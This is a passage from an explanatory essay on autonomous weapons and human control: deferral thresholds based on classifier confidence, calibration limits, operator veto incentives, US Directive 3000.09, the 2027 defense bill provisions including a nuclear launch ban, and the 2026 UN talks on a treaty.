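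Fail-deadly designs make the most sense for nuclear deterrence, where a government wants its enemies to know that destroying its leaders won't prevent retaliation. By most accounts, even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system left the final launch decision to officers in a bunker if contact with Moscow was lost.

An enemy with a jammer can exploit either of the other responses. Jamming takes fail-safe weapons out of the fight, and it cuts fail-dangerous ones off from the person who might have noticed that they were attacking decoys or their own side. A designer can combine the two responses by letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has approved but not start another. This is a sensible default for the truck. A ship under missile attack may need its guns to keep firing at new targets, but its crew is aboard and can stop them without a radio link.

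### Teaching a machine to ask for help

Maps, doctrines and no-fire sectors work when people have defined the exceptions beforehand. If they haven't, the machine has to detect when it needs human help. Engineers call it abstention when a program gives no answer and deferral when it passes the case to a person.

The simplest method uses the program's confidence. A typical classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the only labels are "tank" and "bus", with scores *a* and *b*, then

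*P*(tank) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

If *a* is 5 higher than *b*, the program reports a 99.3 percent probability that it sees a tank. Designers choose a threshold, and the program defers whenever its confidence is lower.

The right threshold depends on the harm that each mistake would do. Let *q* be the probability that an attack would be wrong. As in the break-even test, *W* is the harm of a wrong attack, *M* the harm of blocking a sound one, *h* the share of errors that the operator catches and *f* the share of sound attacks that the operator blocks. Ignoring the operator's time, the expected harm is

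- *q*·*W* if the machine attacks without asking
- *q*·(1 − *h*)·*W* + (1 − *q*)·*f*·*M* if it asks the operator
- (1 − *q*)·*M* if it holds fire without asking.

With *h* at 70 percent and *f* at 2 percent, the earlier examples give these thresholds:

| Situation | Attack without asking if *q* is below | Hold fire without asking if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Truck beside a church (*W* = 3,000 × *M*) | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 920 |
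| Missile approaching a ship (*W* = 2.9 × *M*) | 1 in 100 | 53 percent |

The machine should ask only when *q* is between the two thresholds. If there is a 1 percent chance that attacking the truck would be wrong, the machine should hold fire, because an operator who misses 30 percent of errors would approve too many wrong attacks. An operator with a better picture of the target would catch more errors, so asking would be worthwhile in more cases. The range for the missile is useful only if there is time to ask.

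These thresholds work only if the machine's estimate of *q* is accurate, and a classifier can assign a high probability to the wrong label. The formula for *P*(tank) compares the labels only with each other. An ambulance under a camouflage net is neither a tank nor a bus, but the two probabilities must still add up to 1. If the net raises the "tank" score by 5, the program will assign a 99.3 percent probability to the ambulance being a tank.

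Engineers can calibrate a program, which means adjusting it so that its stated confidence matches its accuracy on average, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy in rare cases. Suppose a program assigns 99.9 percent confidence to its answer in each of 100,000 cases and makes 100 errors, the number expected at that confidence. If only 100 of the cases involve buses and 50 of the errors are among them, the program is well calibrated overall but wrong in half of the bus cases.

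Engineers can also measure how far an image lies from the training data, or train several networks and defer to a person when their outputs differ. But networks trained on the same images may have the same gaps, and the 2025 experiment with radar-image classifiers showed that unfamiliar images are often harmless. The confusion between similar vehicles in the 2026 camouflage test suggests another problem. A program may correctly identify a tank with high confidence but be unable to tell reliably whose it is, so an alarm that measures only confidence in "tank" would not go off.

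### What a good alarm would be worth

Deferral could still be much better than having a person approve everything. In the earlier example of 100,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, suppose an alarm flags 80 of the wrong ones and some of the correct ones. Suppose also that operators catch 70 percent of the errors they see, or 84 percent when errors are common enough to keep them alert. The last row uses the higher figure, which comes from Wolfe's experiment, where people found 84 percent of targets when one picture in ten contained one.

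| Arrangement | Cases a person reviews | Wrong attacks stopped | Sound attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves everything | 100,000 | 70 | 1,998 |
| The alarm flags 25% of sound cases | 25,055 | 56 | about 500 |
| The alarm flags 1% of sound cases | 1,079 | 67 | about 20 |

With the more selective alarm, people stop almost as many wrong attacks while reviewing about 1 percent of the cases and blocking about 1 percent as many sound attacks. This is the best argument for the middle course. It depends only on the alarm sending people the right cases, not on people being better than machines in general.

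The 80 percent figure is invented, however, and the result depends on it. If the alarm flagged only 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations, people would stop about 15 of them. The true figure is difficult to measure, as is a weapon's error rate, because testers can count only the strange cases they thought to include. An enemy can also scatter odd-looking decoys, which would flood the operator with referrals.

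Some errors would not trigger such an alarm. The database record for the school in Minab looked ordinary, and a clear picture of a tank looks the same an hour after a ceasefire as an hour before. A program can flag uncertain sensor data and still have no information showing that its order is wrong. To catch these errors, it needs other sources, such as current maps or messages about a ceasefire, and a rule to stop when they conflict with its instructions.

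### Taking back control

A person may also recognize an exception that the machine misses. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and law student Carolyn Sharp argue that states should build a way for people to take back control even of weapons that normally act alone. They expect such weapons to be lawful and often better than people, but they think the software won't be able to interpret rare situations like the one Petrov faced.

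Jensen and Sharp see three problems with having people intervene. People will hesitate to overrule a machine that is usually right, the intervention must leave the chain of command intact, and someone has to be responsible if it turns out badly. Better machines make the first problem worse, because operators who disagree with them have more reason to think they are mistaken themselves. Jensen and Sharp want commanders to keep telling people that intervention is desirable when circumstances require it.

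Their proposal on responsibility may work against that message. They would punish a person who wrongly stops a weapon from carrying out its task, unless the decision was justified by what the person knew at the time. That exception is fair, but a nervous operator may not trust an investigator to apply it. For example, an operator might see a detail that raises the chance of a civilian target to 1 percent. If an attack would kill 30 people and a delay would do little harm, a veto is clearly right, yet 99 of every 100 such vetoes will look like mistakes afterwards. If operators have to explain every veto but never an approval, they will learn to approve. Investigators should therefore judge vetoes and approvals by the same standard.

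Someone with the courage to speak up may still lack the authority to stop an attack. On the Gettysburg, the strike group's lawyer was among the first to notice the error, but the officer in charge of the group's watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. Firing ranges avoid this delay by letting anyone call a ceasefire, though only the person in charge can restart firing. The same rule would suit a planned strike on a building, which can usually wait. Letting everyone on a warship stop its missile defences would be much riskier, so the commander has to decide beforehand who may stop them and for what reasons.

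Taking back control also requires knowing what the machine is currently set to do. In Hawley's account of the Hornet's loss in 2003, an officer's order to make the Patriot launchers "ready" itself led to the launch. A display showing what each command would do might have prevented the launch.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

American policy contains a rule for exceptional cases. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, says that autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that the United States avoided the word "control" because it might suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. American diplomats argued at the UN that an operator who is "only reflexively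 pressing a button" has control but exercises little judgment, and that people can also exercise judgment through automation.

The directive also requires a weapon to stop or seek further input from its operators if it can't complete an engagement in a way that matches their intentions. This requirement makes the middle course a policy, and it has the same difficulty as deferral, because the weapon has to detect that it is departing from what people intended. The Patriot that classified a Tornado as a missile had no such indication, since its operators wanted it to shoot down missiles.

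Most of the other safeguards apply before anyone uses the weapon. According to the essay in Providence, a panel of two undersecretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviews an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, so it allows autonomous missile defence with less review.

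Deveraux finds much less guidance on when, where and how commanders may use an approved weapon, and recommends training and certifying the people who plan such missions and creating a mishap database like the one for aviation. The Pentagon made minor changes to the directive in 2017 and 2023, and Congress was still basing its work on the 2023 version in June 2026.

### The 2027 defence bill

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would turn much of this policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies more of what it requires. Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. The system must give its controllers adequate data, record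 how it selected targets and have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.

The text also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly had promoted similar language. The committee's Republican majority accepted rules based largely on a Democratic bill, perhaps because the rules leave the Pentagon free to build lethal autonomous weapons. The draft even urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. These requirements cover what an operator can do but don't set a minimum time for doing it, such as the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants.

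The most useful provision for rare cases may be a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If units report near misses honestly, counting them would provide some of the missing evidence on how often operators catch errors, but it would not show how many engagements went normally.

The draft also gives the Pentagon's operational test office the job of checking that weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Testing realistically for rare failures takes an enormous number of trials, so the requirement could easily become a formality.

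The House's draft would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would cover programs like Maven, which leave the attack to people but can influence what they attack.

None of this was law by early December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two versions in mid-October, when the full House had passed its bill but the Senate's was still the committee's text. *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that on 8 December negotiators were still writing the final bill and had dropped provisions on military integration with Israel. A committee's approval therefore doesn't guarantee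 that a provision will survive.

### Why nuclear launch gets an absolute rule

The Senate committee treated nuclear weapons differently. Its text would forbid using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", regardless of context. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee's ban would give legal force to part of the promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Without a law, a later administration could drop that promise.

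The break-even test helps explain why an absolute rule makes sense here. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people and start a war that kills far more, so *W* is enormous. Waiting for a person does less harm if the country has submarines or other forces that would survive an attack and could retaliate later. The rule also slows down almost no ordinary cases, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A ban on automatic fire by warships, by contrast, would interfere every time a ship faced a salvo of missiles.

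Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so nobody has examples of a real attack on which to train or test a program. A program that classified every warning as false would have a perfect record but would be useless as a warning system. People have no experience of a real attack either, but they can ask whether the supposed attack makes sense.

The argument is weaker for a country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike, because it could lose the ability to retaliate by waiting. Such a country has more reason to automate, and its enemies then have more to fear from a false alarm.

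An absolute rule about the launch decision also leaves the information behind it largely unregulated. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all began in warning systems. A president could order a launch because of a mistaken AI assessment, even though no machine made the decision. The Nuclear Posture Review is broader, promising a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. The Senate text also omits a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on 2 June.

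### The UN talks after November 2026

No international rule yet specifies which cases need a person. The expert group's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is flexible enough for governments that disagree to accept, but it leaves them to decide what each context requires. The ICRC nevertheless said in August that the draft elements were a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

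The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. The ICRC therefore does not regard unpredictable outcomes as rare. Its argument is true of a drone that searches a wide area for hours, but applies much less to a weapon confined to a small area for 30 minutes. Limits on place and time could therefore matter as much in a treaty as human approval.

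The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the weapons. The convention works by consensus, so their opposition was enough to block a mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one.

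The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward" after more than a decade of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Stop Killer Robots said the compromise would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In March, an expert quoted by ThePrint expected the talks to miss that deadline.
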